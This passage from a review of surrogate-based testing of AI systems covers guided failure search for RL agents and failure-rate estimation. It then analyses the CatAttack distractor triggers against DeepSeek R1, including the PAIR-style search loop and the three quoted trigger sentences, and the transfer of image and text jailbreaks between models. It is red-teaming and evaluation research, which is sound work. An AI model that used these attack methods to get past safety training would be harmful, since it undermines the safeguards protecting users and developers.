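These figures give transfer rates of about 20% for driving and 3% for the humanoid. A 3% rate would be low for an image experiment, but it is far above the humanoid's base failure rate of about 0.0009%.

The savings in time are smaller than the savings in episodes because training the predictor also takes time. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours to find a failure, while the guided search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The guided search was therefore 61 times faster, although it reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 3,100. For driving, it was 27 times faster and reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 198. With a physical robot or a human supervisor, each episode would cost much more, so the training time would matter less.

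Replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training worked less well. On the median humanoid, it needed about a tenth as many episodes as random testing but about 300 times as many as the predictor, because an agent can learn to handle the particular conditions it trained on without becoming safe in similar ones. One humanoid agent no longer failed under any of the old conditions, so the tester had to switch to random testing after trying them all. The driving agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, so fewer than 20 training tracks belonged to the test distribution, and none of those caused a failure.

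Searching harder on the surrogate also helped. When Uesato and colleagues scored ten times as many starting conditions before each run, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell to 3 for driving and 11 for the humanoid. In some of the image experiments, by contrast, a stronger attack on the surrogate transferred worse. The harder search may have worked here because the candidates were all ordinary starting conditions, which left less room to exploit the surrogate's errors.

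Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also trained a predictor on failures from the agent's training, but then modified the starting conditions to raise the predicted chance of failure. They kept these conditions within the limits used in training. Across parking, humanoid and driving tasks, this search found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues.

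### Estimating the failure rate

A search that favours dangerous conditions will find failures more often than they occur in normal use. To recover the true rate, Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling, which gives each failure a weight to correct for how often the tester chose its starting condition:

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of episodes, and cᵢ is 1 if the target failed in episode i and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ compares how often the starting condition xᵢ ordinarily occurs, p(xᵢ), with how often the tester draws it, q(xᵢ).

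For example, suppose that 1% of starting conditions are dangerous and lead to failure 10% of the time, while the rest lead to failure 0.01% of the time. The true failure rate is about 0.11%. If the tester spends half the episodes on the dangerous conditions, those conditions come up 50 times as often as usual, so each failure there counts as 1/50 of a failure. The other conditions come up about half as often as usual, so each failure there counts as almost two. Dividing the weighted total by the number of episodes gives, on average, the correct rate of 0.11%.

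If the predictor is poor and picks out the wrong 1%, half the episodes go to conditions no more dangerous than most, and the dangerous ones come up about half as often as in random testing. The tester then needs roughly twice as many episodes for the same precision, but the estimate is still correct on average. The predictor affects only which conditions the tester runs, and every outcome still comes from the target.

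The estimator is correct on average only if every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of being drawn. Even then, a single estimate can be inaccurate. If the predictor scores a dangerous condition as nearly safe, most test campaigns will never draw it and will underestimate the failure rate, while the occasional campaign that does draw it will greatly overestimate the rate. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator can often be too low for this reason. They expect the problem to be limited, because a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the danger. Their humanoid predictor also gives higher scores to poses unlike any in its training data.

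A tester can add further protection by running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the number of tests. Another option is to mix ordinary draws into the guided ones, as *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does when choosing scenarios for training robots. If a tenth of the draws are ordinary, no starting condition can have a weight above 10.

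The most efficient way to choose conditions is to draw each one in proportion to its ordinary frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If one of two equally common conditions is four times as likely to cause a failure, it comes up twice as often as the other. As in the search, h cancels out, since doubling every predicted probability leaves these proportions unchanged.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. For driving, the guided estimator needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 and 510,000. These reductions, about 15-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a first failure. An accurate estimate requires sampling all the kinds of dangerous conditions that matter, whereas a search can succeed by finding just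 one.

The guided estimates therefore suggest that the predictors missed no large group of failures. However, to find the true failure rates, Uesato and colleagues ran 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. Nobody could run that many on a target that is slow or expensive to query, so the method gives less assurance there.

The same kind of correction works for estimating average performance, though the savings are smaller. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a surrogate to choose which test questions to label, then weighted the results. The estimate's error was typically 32% lower than with the same number of random questions, and the surrogate could be a tenth of the target's size. The method did badly in one case, which they traced to a dataset with many incorrect labels.

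### Whether weaker versions fail in the same ways

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the target's failures. Uesato and colleagues call it "insufficient" when the two sets of failures look nothing alike. Their speed-ups show that the assumption held well enough for their agents, but the test was favourable because the weaker agents came from the same training run as the target and faced much the same task. In Go, by contrast, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that attacks trained on one saved version of an engine did worse against another.

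An earlier version of an agent can be more reliable than a later one. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from across its training and found that reliability rose and fell. Random testing could not rank most of them, because 36 of the 50 had still not failed by the end of the evaluation. The guided estimator selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing selected. The humanoid results in the table therefore come from the version that seemed most reliable, which was not necessarily the last.

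Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test the assumption more directly in *DreamTest*. They ran the final version of a parking agent from 4,547 starting conditions in its training record. In these reruns, 71 recorded failures became successes and 20 recorded successes became failures, which lowered the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%.

These figures imply that the final agent failed on roughly 40% of the conditions where an earlier version had failed, compared with about 0.5% of those where an earlier version had succeeded. An earlier failure was therefore a very strong predictor of failure in the final agent, but nearly a third of the final agent's failures came from conditions that an earlier version had handled. Some of the differences between versions may reflect chance rather than learning, since an agent's outcomes can vary from run to run.

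Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that learns from every step of each episode in the training record, whereas earlier predictors learned only from starting conditions and outcomes. It simulates how a new episode might unfold. For the same number of simulator runs, its best combinations with a search method found 29% more new failures than the strongest alternative in parking, 22% more with a humanoid and 79% more in driving. Training the predictor takes no extra runs, but it requires the full record, which an outside tester is unlikely to have.

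A developer can also create a weaker version deliberately. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a language model that had received extra training to write secure code. This training changes the probability of each word or symbol the model might write next. The researchers reversed and exaggerated this change to produce a version that failed much more often. In one example, it failed in 124 of 1,024 runs.

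They then estimated the target's failure rate in two ways. The first measures how quickly the failure rate changes as the weakening increases and extends that trend back to the target. Of 41 estimates made this way, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct testing. The second reweights the weakened version's failures by how likely the target is to write the same output. Unlike the method of Uesato and colleagues, it takes outputs from the weakened version and uses the target only to compute probabilities.

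Reweighting worked well when the target and its weakened version made the same mistakes. But in one coding task, none of the target's failing programs appeared among the weakened version's failures, and the reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the true rate. The estimate based on the trend was about 30% too high. Uesato and colleagues described this problem, in which an estimator is correct on average but can still be far off when the weaker version rarely produces the target's failures.

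### When the cheap stand-in is a simulator

The assumption held up much less well when the tester kept the same agent but replaced a detailed simulator with a simpler one. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran two automated driving systems through 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. The simpler ones left out details of sensing and physics, and ran about two to four times as fast. The two kinds gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but in almost all of those scenarios nothing went wrong.

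Only 6.5% of the simple simulator's failures recurred in the detailed one for one system, and 9.3% for the other. The paper's figures are not fully consistent, but taken at face value they imply that about 15% of all scenarios failed in the detailed simulator for the first system and about 7% for the second. A failure in the simple simulator therefore made a failure in the detailed one less likely than usual for the first system and only slightly more likely for the second. In a scenario where another car cuts into the lane, searching only in the simple simulator found no failures that recurred in the detailed one. Searching only in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures per campaign, with about half as many tests.

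Sorokin and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict when the two simulators would agree. They used the simple simulator only where agreement seemed likely, and found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as with the detailed simulator alone in the same search time. They credit the classifier for this gain, but most of it seems to come from mixing the two simulators, since using the classifier found only 17% and 22% more failures than choosing between them at random. The classifier also missed real failures. They reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator in the detailed one, and 20% failed in an emergency-braking task and 16% in a highway task.

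An unreliable simulator can still help a tester who wants an overall success rate rather than a list of failures. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) tests a robot in a random sample of environments, both in reality and in simulation. It then uses the paired results to correct an estimate from many more simulated runs.

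## Reasoning models: misleading sentences found on DeepSeek V3 and tried on DeepSeek R1

Reasoning models are language models that write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which makes each query slow and expensive. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) wanted to find sentences that mislead one such model, DeepSeek R1, on mathematics problems. They searched using DeepSeek V3, a weaker and cheaper model from the same company that doesn't reason at such length. The two models are related, and in the image experiments, attacks transferred best from surrogates in the target's own family.

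The researchers looked for triggers, short pieces of text that anyone can add to any problem without changing the question. They named the method CatAttack after one trigger they found, a remark about how much cats sleep.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes an earlier search of this kind, on models that answer questions about a passage of text. The search used the gradients of a deliberately simple surrogate, BiDAF, to find word sequences that made it give a chosen wrong answer. On who, when and where questions, the sequences worked nearly half the time on BiDAF and transferred to some degree to three other models. This method requires white-box access to the surrogate, while CatAttack needs only the surrogate's answers because another language model proposes the wording.

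### The search on V3

The search used V3 as the surrogate, OpenAI's GPT-4o as an attacker that rewrites problems, and a third model as a judge. For each problem, it ran as follows:

1. The attacker receives the problem, its correct answer and a record of the attempts that have failed so far. It proposes some words to put before or after the problem.
2. The attacker criticises its own proposal, checking that the problem still asks the same thing, and revises it if necessary.
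3. V3 answers the revised problem.
4. The judge compares V3's answer with the correct one.
5. If V3 was right, the attempt joins the record and the attacker tries again. The search stops at the first wrong answer or after 20 attempts.

The loop adapts PAIR, a method for finding prompts that get a chatbot past its safety training. Rajeev and colleagues also tried reasoning models as the attacker, but the models' long reasoning filled the context window well before the attempts ran out.

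The attacker's instructions included sample alterations, such as extra question marks, an irrelevant physics formula and the question "The answer is 4, right?". One of the three triggers the search found, "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", is close to that last sample, so part of what the search found was an idea the researchers had supplied.

Anyone can paste the finished triggers into a new problem without knowing its correct answer, which Rajeev and colleagues count as a strength of their attack. But the search for those triggers used the correct answer in both the attacker's and the judge's instructions, so a tester couldn't run it on problems nobody has solved.

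### From 574 candidates to about 55 errors

The search began with 2,000 problems, ranging from word problems to olympiad questions. V3 got 382 of them wrong, which left 1,618 to attack. Within 20 attempts, the attacker found versions of 574 of these (35%) that V3 got wrong.

That 35% is weak evidence of any particular sentence's effect, because the attacker had so many tries. If each altered version had only a 2.2% chance of drawing a wrong answer, 20 tries would produce at least one wrong answer on about 35% of problems. V3's ordinary inconsistency might account for much of the 35%. It had already answered 19% of the unaltered problems wrong, and it would presumably get some of the others wrong if asked again in slightly different words.

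The researchers then gave the 574 candidates to R1, which answered 114 of them wrongly, a transfer rate of about 20%. Nearly all the queries went to the surrogate, V3. The 1,044 problems on which the attack failed took 20 attempts each, so counting the successful ones too, V3 must have answered more than 21,000 altered problems.

Rajeev and colleagues then checked R1's wrong answers by hand, comparing the altered problems with the originals and solving them independently. Only 60% of the altered problems, or about 68 of 114, had kept their meaning. In about 80% of those 68, R1's answer differed from the human solution, which leaves about 55 real errors. That is just under 10% of the 574 candidates, half the rate before the check. The self-critique step should have prevented changes in meaning, but 40% of the apparent successes on R1 came from problems whose meaning had changed.

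The transfer rate for valid candidates may be a little higher than 10%, because the 460 candidates that R1 answered correctly probably also include some problems whose meaning changed, and these don't belong in the denominator. If 60% of the 460 had kept their meaning, the rate would be 16%. The real share is probably higher than 60%, because a correct answer to a changed question will usually be marked wrong, which concentrates the changed questions among the 114 counted as failures. The rate seems likely to be between 10% and 16%.

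It is unknown how often R1 would have missed the same 574 problems in their original wording. They are not a random sample, since V3 had answered each of them wrongly at least once, and a model is more likely to miss problems that another model has missed. Running R1 on the originals would have taken 574 more queries and shown how much the added words contributed to its errors.

The paper's three illustrations of V3's failures show how hard these successes are to score. In one problem, Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. V3's answer for Bob's weight changed from 171.43 to 160 after the attacker added the question about 175. But 160 is correct, since Jim then weighs 40 pounds, and 160 minus 120 is 40, a quarter of 160. The reference answer was presumably wrong, and the search recorded a success because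 V3's answer no longer matched it.

In another example, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and earns back her outlay in ten months, so her monthly revenue must be $4,000. The attacker added "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments", and V3 answered $4,625, which is the revenue Kim would need if she saved 20% of her profit each month and paid off the store with the rest. V3 seems to have treated the advice as part of the problem. This is an understandable mistake because the problem is about money, whereas the same advice would be much easier to ignore in a geometry question.

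Only the remaining example shows a clear failure. In it, V3 has to find the probability of at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips, given that the first two are heads. Adding the remark about cats changed V3's answer from the correct 7/128 to 7/32.

### Three sentences on new problems

Rajeev and colleagues chose three triggers that had misled R1 and didn't depend on the problem: the savings advice, the cat fact and the question about 175. They added each one to 225 new problems and ran every version six times. The targets were R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. Although the problems were new, this was not quite zero-shot transfer for R1, because its own answers had helped to select the triggers.

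The table gives the results as multiples of each model's error rate without a trigger. The paper's results identify the triggers only by number, so the column headings are based on the assumption that the numbers follow the order in which the paper introduces the triggers.

| Target | Error rate without a trigger | Savings advice | Cat fact | Question about 175 | Wrong with any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
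| R1 | 1.5% | 1.7× | 1.0× | 2.0× | 3.0× (4.5%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.8% | 1.94× | 1.24× | 1.24× | 2.83× (8.0%) |

According to the paper's abstract, the triggers cause a "greater than 300% increase" in the likelihood of a wrong answer. Going from 1.5% to 4.5% is a 200% increase, and the distilled model's increase was 183%. The error may have come from confusing a rise *to* 300% of the baseline with a rise *of* 300%. The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* repeats it in a heading, "300 percent more errors", but correctly describes a threefold jump in the text. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), three of whose authors also worked on CatAttack, states that the triggers "triple error rates".

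The abstract also says that the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in the results it left R1's error rate unchanged and raised the distilled model's by about a quarter. Even if the triggers were numbered in a different order, no single one more than doubled either model's error rate.

A bigger problem is that the threefold figure gives the attack three chances. It counts a problem if any of the three triggers produced a wrong answer, whereas the baseline appears to be the ordinary error rate, averaged over ten runs of the original problem. Suppose the triggers did nothing at all, and R1 made random errors 1.5% of the time. The chance of at least one error in three tries would be

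1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4%

which is almost exactly the 4.5% that Rajeev and colleagues report. For the distilled model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, slightly more than the 8.0% they found.

The triggers may still work, because this calculation assumes that errors fall on problems at random. In practice, a model tends to miss the same hard problems repeatedly, so three tries add fewer new failures. If R1's errors all came from a few problems that it misses half the time, three tries without any trigger would give about 2.6%. The combined score could therefore reflect a substantial effect or none. The researchers had ten runs of each original problem, so they could have settled this by counting how many originals R1 missed at least once in three runs.

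The single-trigger results are a better guide because they give the model one chance to err on each problem, both with and without a trigger. On average, a trigger raised the error rate by 57% for R1 and 47% for the distilled model. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to about 2.4%, or roughly two more wrong answers in 225 problems. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and with so few errors, a handful of problems that the model answers inconsistently could account for much of the difference.

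The three triggers made R1 fail on 1.5% to 3% of new problems, whereas about 10% of the original candidates had produced real errors. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of problems. Each original candidate paired a problem with a sentence, and the search had kept only problems on which V3 was already unreliable. Katzir and Elovici similarly found that, for images of digits, the choice of image affected transfer much more than the particular alteration did. A tester who wants a list of R1's failures might therefore do better to use V3 to select difficult problems than to look for a sentence that works on every problem.

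### The revised paper and later tests

Rajeev and colleagues posted their paper in March 2025 and revised it in July. Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a summary of the revised version, describes a larger test on 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The test covered more models, including Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-4, and some became up to 700% more likely to give a wrong answer.

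A test on 1,000 problems is much more informative than one on 225, but the 700% is hard to interpret without the error rates. Bamgbose and colleagues describe GSM8K as nearly saturated, and when a model rarely fails, a small rise in errors is a large percentage increase. A model whose error rate rises from 0.5% to 4% has a 700% increase but still gets 96% of the problems right. The figure may also repeat the earlier mistake. Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, the code released by the company where several of the researchers work, defines the attack's success as a multiple of the ordinary error rate, so someone could easily report a sevenfold rate, which is a 600% increase, as "700% more".

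Rajeev and colleagues also tested some defences in the revised paper. According to Weights & Biases, telling the model to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors without eliminating them. Further training on examples made some models more robust, but triggers that had not appeared in the training still caused failures. A developer could therefore protect a model against the three published sentences without fixing the underlying weakness. Because Rajeev and colleagues published their triggers and the models' responses, a model that now ignores the cat fact may simply have seen it in training.

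Few independent checks of the attack exist. The entry *Cat Triggered Reasoning Error* in the vulnerability database of Promptfoo, a vendor of AI testing tools, describes the paper's findings but includes no independent reproduction. Nobody seems to have published a test of the three sentences on the leading reasoning models of 2026, so it is unclear whether they still work.

There is better evidence that irrelevant text in general still causes errors. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) traces this finding to Shi and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that irrelevant sentences could substantially reduce accuracy on grade-school problems. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 language models answered 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage reduced the share of answers with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. Models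 that reason by default lost as much accuracy as the others.

A loss of 12 percentage points is far larger than any the CatAttack triggers caused in R1. The exam was much harder for the models, which gave them more chances to make mistakes, but the kind of distraction may matter too. *DAGGER* (2026) argues that a model can filter out a randomly appended sentence by its surface features, while a distractor that mentions the people and quantities in the problem is harder to dismiss. Its benchmark adds such distractors to mathematics problems in Bangla. The argument fits the store problem, where V3 went wrong by using savings advice in a calculation about money. It also suggests that CatAttack was weaker because its sentences had to suit any problem.

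*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) extends this kind of test to Claude 3.7 as well as R1, and to multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. It also describes training models to resist the distractors. These later experiments measure how vulnerable models are to distraction, but they don't repeat the transfer from V3 to R1, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from the original paper.

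### Longer answers

The triggers may also make reasoning models write longer answers, which costs money even when the answer is right. Rajeev and colleagues compared the length of each answer with and without a trigger, and reported how often the answer with the trigger exceeded a given multiple of the original length.

| Target | More than 1.5 times as long | More than twice as long | More than four times as long |
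|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

The March version reports only these lengths, not error rates, for o1 and o3-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models. It therefore doesn't support the paper's statement that the triggers carry over to o1, unless a longer answer counts as a failure.

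The length comparison also needs a control. A reasoning model's answers to the same problem can vary widely in length, so some will be 1.5 times as long on a second run even without a trigger. The number of answers that shrank by the same factor is missing. If the triggers had no effect, that number should be about the same as the number that grew.

Two of R1's answers, which the paper prints in part, show why a single comparison can mislead. One was to a geometry problem whose correct answer is 61. R1 originally used 2,346 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) on this problem, but it used 16,420 when the question about 175 was added. It made an error early, ran into contradictions and settled on 175, explaining that the problem had suggested this number, so the trigger clearly influenced that answer.

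The other problem is to find the range of a number k, and R1 originally got it right in 5,602 tokens. With the savings advice added, it used 11,291 tokens and dropped the condition that the whole interval must lie where the function is defined. The printed solution does not refer to savings. R1 might have made the same slip on another run of the original problem.

V3 is also a limited surrogate for a model that reasons at length. The search ignored length and stopped when V3 gave a wrong answer, so any trigger that lengthened R1's reasoning did so by accident. The search would also have discarded every problem that V3 handled well, including any that cause trouble only for a model that reasons at length.

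Bamgbose and colleagues found such problems. They wrote 150 prompts that call for a brief reply, such as questions with no answer or questions that refer to a document that doesn't exist, and used them to compare reasoning models with GPT-4o, which is not specifically trained to reason. One category consisted of 25 convoluted questions that need no answer. GPT-4o responded acceptably to all 25, while R1 and o3-mini failed on every one. A tester who used GPT-4o as the surrogate for that category would have found nothing to send to R1.

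The comparison is slightly unfair to the reasoning models, because the scores apply a 1,000-token limit and the judge marked any unnecessary response as wrong. Simple instructions about how to respond raised R1's score in the same category to 76%, but o3-mini's only to 4%. Claude 3.7 with reasoning switched on also beat GPT-4o on the nonexistent documents, by 96% to 72%. But a tester who wants to find over-long reasoning needs a surrogate that reasons too, such as a small distilled model, even though each query will cost more than one to a model that answers directly.

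## Vision-language and language models: where transfer often failed

Vision-language models take images and text as input and reply in text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested on a large scale whether altered images that jailbreak one such model also work on others, and found almost no transfer. Earlier results had given good reason to expect it. Attacks on image classifiers often transferred, and Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that strings of text found by attacking open chatbots also worked on commercial ones.

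### Pictures that override refusals

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They studied more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. Each has a vision encoder that turns a picture into numbers, a language model that writes the reply, and a connector that translates between the two. The researchers adjusted a picture until the attacked model gave harmful and useful answers to many requests, then showed the same picture to other models. Claude 3 Opus scored the replies, and the score for the unadjusted picture served as the baseline.

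The search found a working adversarial image for each of 30 surrogate models in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the model had safety training. None of these images transferred to another model, even one that shared the surrogate's encoder or language model. The researchers also searched for a single image that would work on a set of eight models. They did this for three sets, and each image worked on all eight models in its set but on none outside it.

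Attack pictures did partly transfer between nearly identical models. Four models started from the same weights, including the connector's, and differed only in how much extra training data they received. A picture made on one of them raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the surrogate. Transfer also faded as a single model continued its training. A picture made after one pass through the training data produced a score of about 40% when tried after three passes, compared with roughly 30% with no attack.

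A single change in the training procedure was enough to prevent transfer. Some developers train in two stages, first the connector with the language model frozen, then both together. Others train both together from the start, in a single stage. Images made on a one-stage model failed on its two-stage counterpart, even though both models had started from identical weights. The extra stage gives the connector a different starting point for the joint training, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the connector is critical to whether an image transfers.

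A tester with enough near-copies of the target can still succeed. When Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight near-copies at once, the resulting image worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack would, unless the target was the two-stage model, where it failed completely. A developer could assemble such a set from saved versions of its own model, but an outsider usually could not.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may give the attacker's search too much freedom. There are about 10^1,900,000 possible images of 512 by 512 pixels, but at most about 10^104 possible strings of 20 tokens. With so many options, the search can easily find an image that works on the models under attack and no others. This would also explain why attacking eight models took no more steps than attacking one.

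Gupta and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, blame the connector more directly. They argue that it gives each language model its own internal encoding of the picture, and that attacks on internal encodings rarely transfer. They compared models on 100 test images and found that no two had similar encodings after the connector. When they bypassed the connector and altered the encoding itself, the attack transferred.

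Text-only attacks were also tested on models from the same suite. Strings found using two models worked up to 100% of the time on some of the other 14 and never on others. The strings seemed to work best on models with the same language model as the surrogates, while sharing a vision encoder made little difference.

### Text triggers retested

Text attacks also sometimes failed to transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) retested Zou and colleagues' claim of transfer on 13 open models. They ran the trigger search three times on each of the three sets of surrogates that had worked best in the original study. They measured success as the increase in harmful responses compared with the same requests without the trigger. Some triggers transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the results across all 13 models were inconsistent.

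Triggers transferred worst to models trained on human preferences, meaning models adjusted towards the responses people rate more highly. The average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. The measure counts any decrease as zero, so an average of zero implies that none of the triggers raised the rate.

Preference-trained surrogates did not solve the problem. Triggers found on the smaller Llama 2 chat model failed on the larger one, and vice versa, but the search often failed on the surrogate as well. On the larger model, two of the three runs found no working trigger within 24 hours. The average increase in success rate was 4 percentage points, which means the third run's trigger worked on just three of its 25 requests. Poor transfer between these models therefore partly reflects a weak search, which was not the case with the pictures.

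Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example responses were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues trained one such model on responses from Llama2-7B-Chat. It gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of ordinary harmful requests, almost as rarely as the model it imitated, but the search found effective triggers for it within a few steps. A low failure rate on ordinary requests does not reliably predict how a model will behave under attack.

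Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew few conclusions from either result because OpenAI may have patched the models against known triggers or filtered the inputs.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied why some triggers transfer and others don't. They generated 10,000 triggers for each of four small open models and measured each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. Triggers worked best when the request activated this direction weakly and when the trigger pushed the activity strongly away from it. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a trigger for one would work on the other.

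Triggers found on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's triggers did to Llama. Ball and colleagues describe this as better transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one, which would favour well-defended surrogates, as with hardened image classifiers. But Qwen was also the most vulnerable to its own triggers, so it may simply be an easier target.

### Wrong descriptions of pictures

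Transfer rates are much higher when the aim is to make a model misdescribe a picture. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered 100 pictures so that commercial models would describe each one as if it were a different picture the researchers had chosen. Their surrogates were three versions of CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with text. They changed each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels.

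The researchers measured success in two ways. First, the target described both the altered picture and the chosen one, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counted as a success. Second, they listed keywords for each chosen picture, and GPT-4o checked how many of them the target's description contained.

| Target | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | All keywords |
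|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 3% |

Chance similarity probably explains few of these successes, even though the cut-off of 0.3 sounds lenient. An older attack with the same limit on pixel changes scored at most 2% on GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5, so descriptions of unrelated pictures rarely pass. The all-keywords test may be too strict, because even a good description of the chosen picture might omit a keyword. Applying the test to descriptions of the unaltered chosen pictures would show how high the success rate could go.

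Reasoning did not clearly protect the models. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the models reason only in text, and their vision components are much the same as in ordinary models. The success rate depended heavily on the size of the change, and halving the permitted change reduced it to 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) present an attack of this kind and report that it consistently outperforms earlier ones on both open and commercial models. They say the earlier attacks, including the one by Li and colleagues, have had limited success against advanced commercial models.

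### Why misdescriptions transfer better than jailbreaks

The task probably explains part of the difference. Each altered picture had to produce one wrong description, while each jailbreak picture had to override refusals for many different requests. Misdescription may also depend mainly on the vision encoder, and Jia and colleagues note that many vision-language models use encoders such as CLIP. An attacker who makes a picture of a dog look like a cake to several versions of CLIP has a good chance of doing the same to an unfamiliar encoder.

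This limits the explanation that Gupta and colleagues give. Differences between connectors cannot stop every altered picture from transferring, because misdescriptions do transfer. The two results could both hold if connectors process ordinary content similarly but vary in how they process everything else. Every developer trains the connector to handle cakes correctly, so a picture that the encoder represents as a cake should reach any language model as a cake. A jailbreak picture need not resemble anything, and nothing in training would make two connectors process it the same way. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

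How similar the surrogate is to the target matters for both tasks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) compares attacks developed on ALBEF, a small open model, for the task of finding the right caption for a picture. One established attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on ALBEF itself and 87.1% on TCL, which combines pictures and text in a similar way. It succeeded about 63% of the time on two versions of CLIP, which encodes pictures and text separately.

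Commercial models are usually less similar to any available surrogate. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) gives this as the reason for using several surrogates against them. *ADVEDM* (2025), which tries to change how a model perceives chosen objects in a scene, reports that success fell by roughly 20% and 30% for its two methods when the attacker had no knowledge of the target instead of partial knowledge.

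Adding surrogates helped in some experiments and not in others. Li and colleagues lost about 40% of their success when they used one surrogate instead of three, but using eight unrelated surrogates didn't help Schaeffer and colleagues. Adding surrogates probably helps only if they share the feature of the target that the attack exploits. The versions of CLIP were apparently similar enough to the commercial models' encoders, but none of the eight jailbroken models shared a connector with the target.

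Fitting the surrogates more closely can also reduce transfer, as it did with image classifiers. Of the versions of Li and colleagues' attack, the one that best matched the chosen picture on the surrogates had the lowest success on the targets. For attacks on image-text matching, *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improved transfer by 8 to 15 percentage points with a simpler method that, among other changes, dropped a final stage of optimisation on the surrogate.

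### How the definition of success changes the rates

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from scoring. Niu and colleagues claimed in 2024 that their jailbreak pictures transferred to several vision-language models, which seems to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues. But they counted any reply that did not begin with a standard refusal as a success, even if it was nonsense. They also gave no base failure rates. Schaeffer and colleagues sent the request from one of Niu's published examples to the same target without the picture, and received almost the same harmful reply.

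Studies of misdescription face a similar problem when they count any large error as a success, because the attack doesn't have to produce a chosen description. The study of attacks crafted on ALBEF also tested them on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. It counts a success when CLIP's score for how well the description matches the picture falls below a cut-off, and averages the results over cut-offs from 0.20 to 0.40. CLIP often scores correct captions at around 0.3, so at the higher cut-offs many descriptions of unaltered pictures would also count as failures. These success rates may therefore include a high base failure rate, and they can't be compared with those of Li and colleagues, who required a chosen description.

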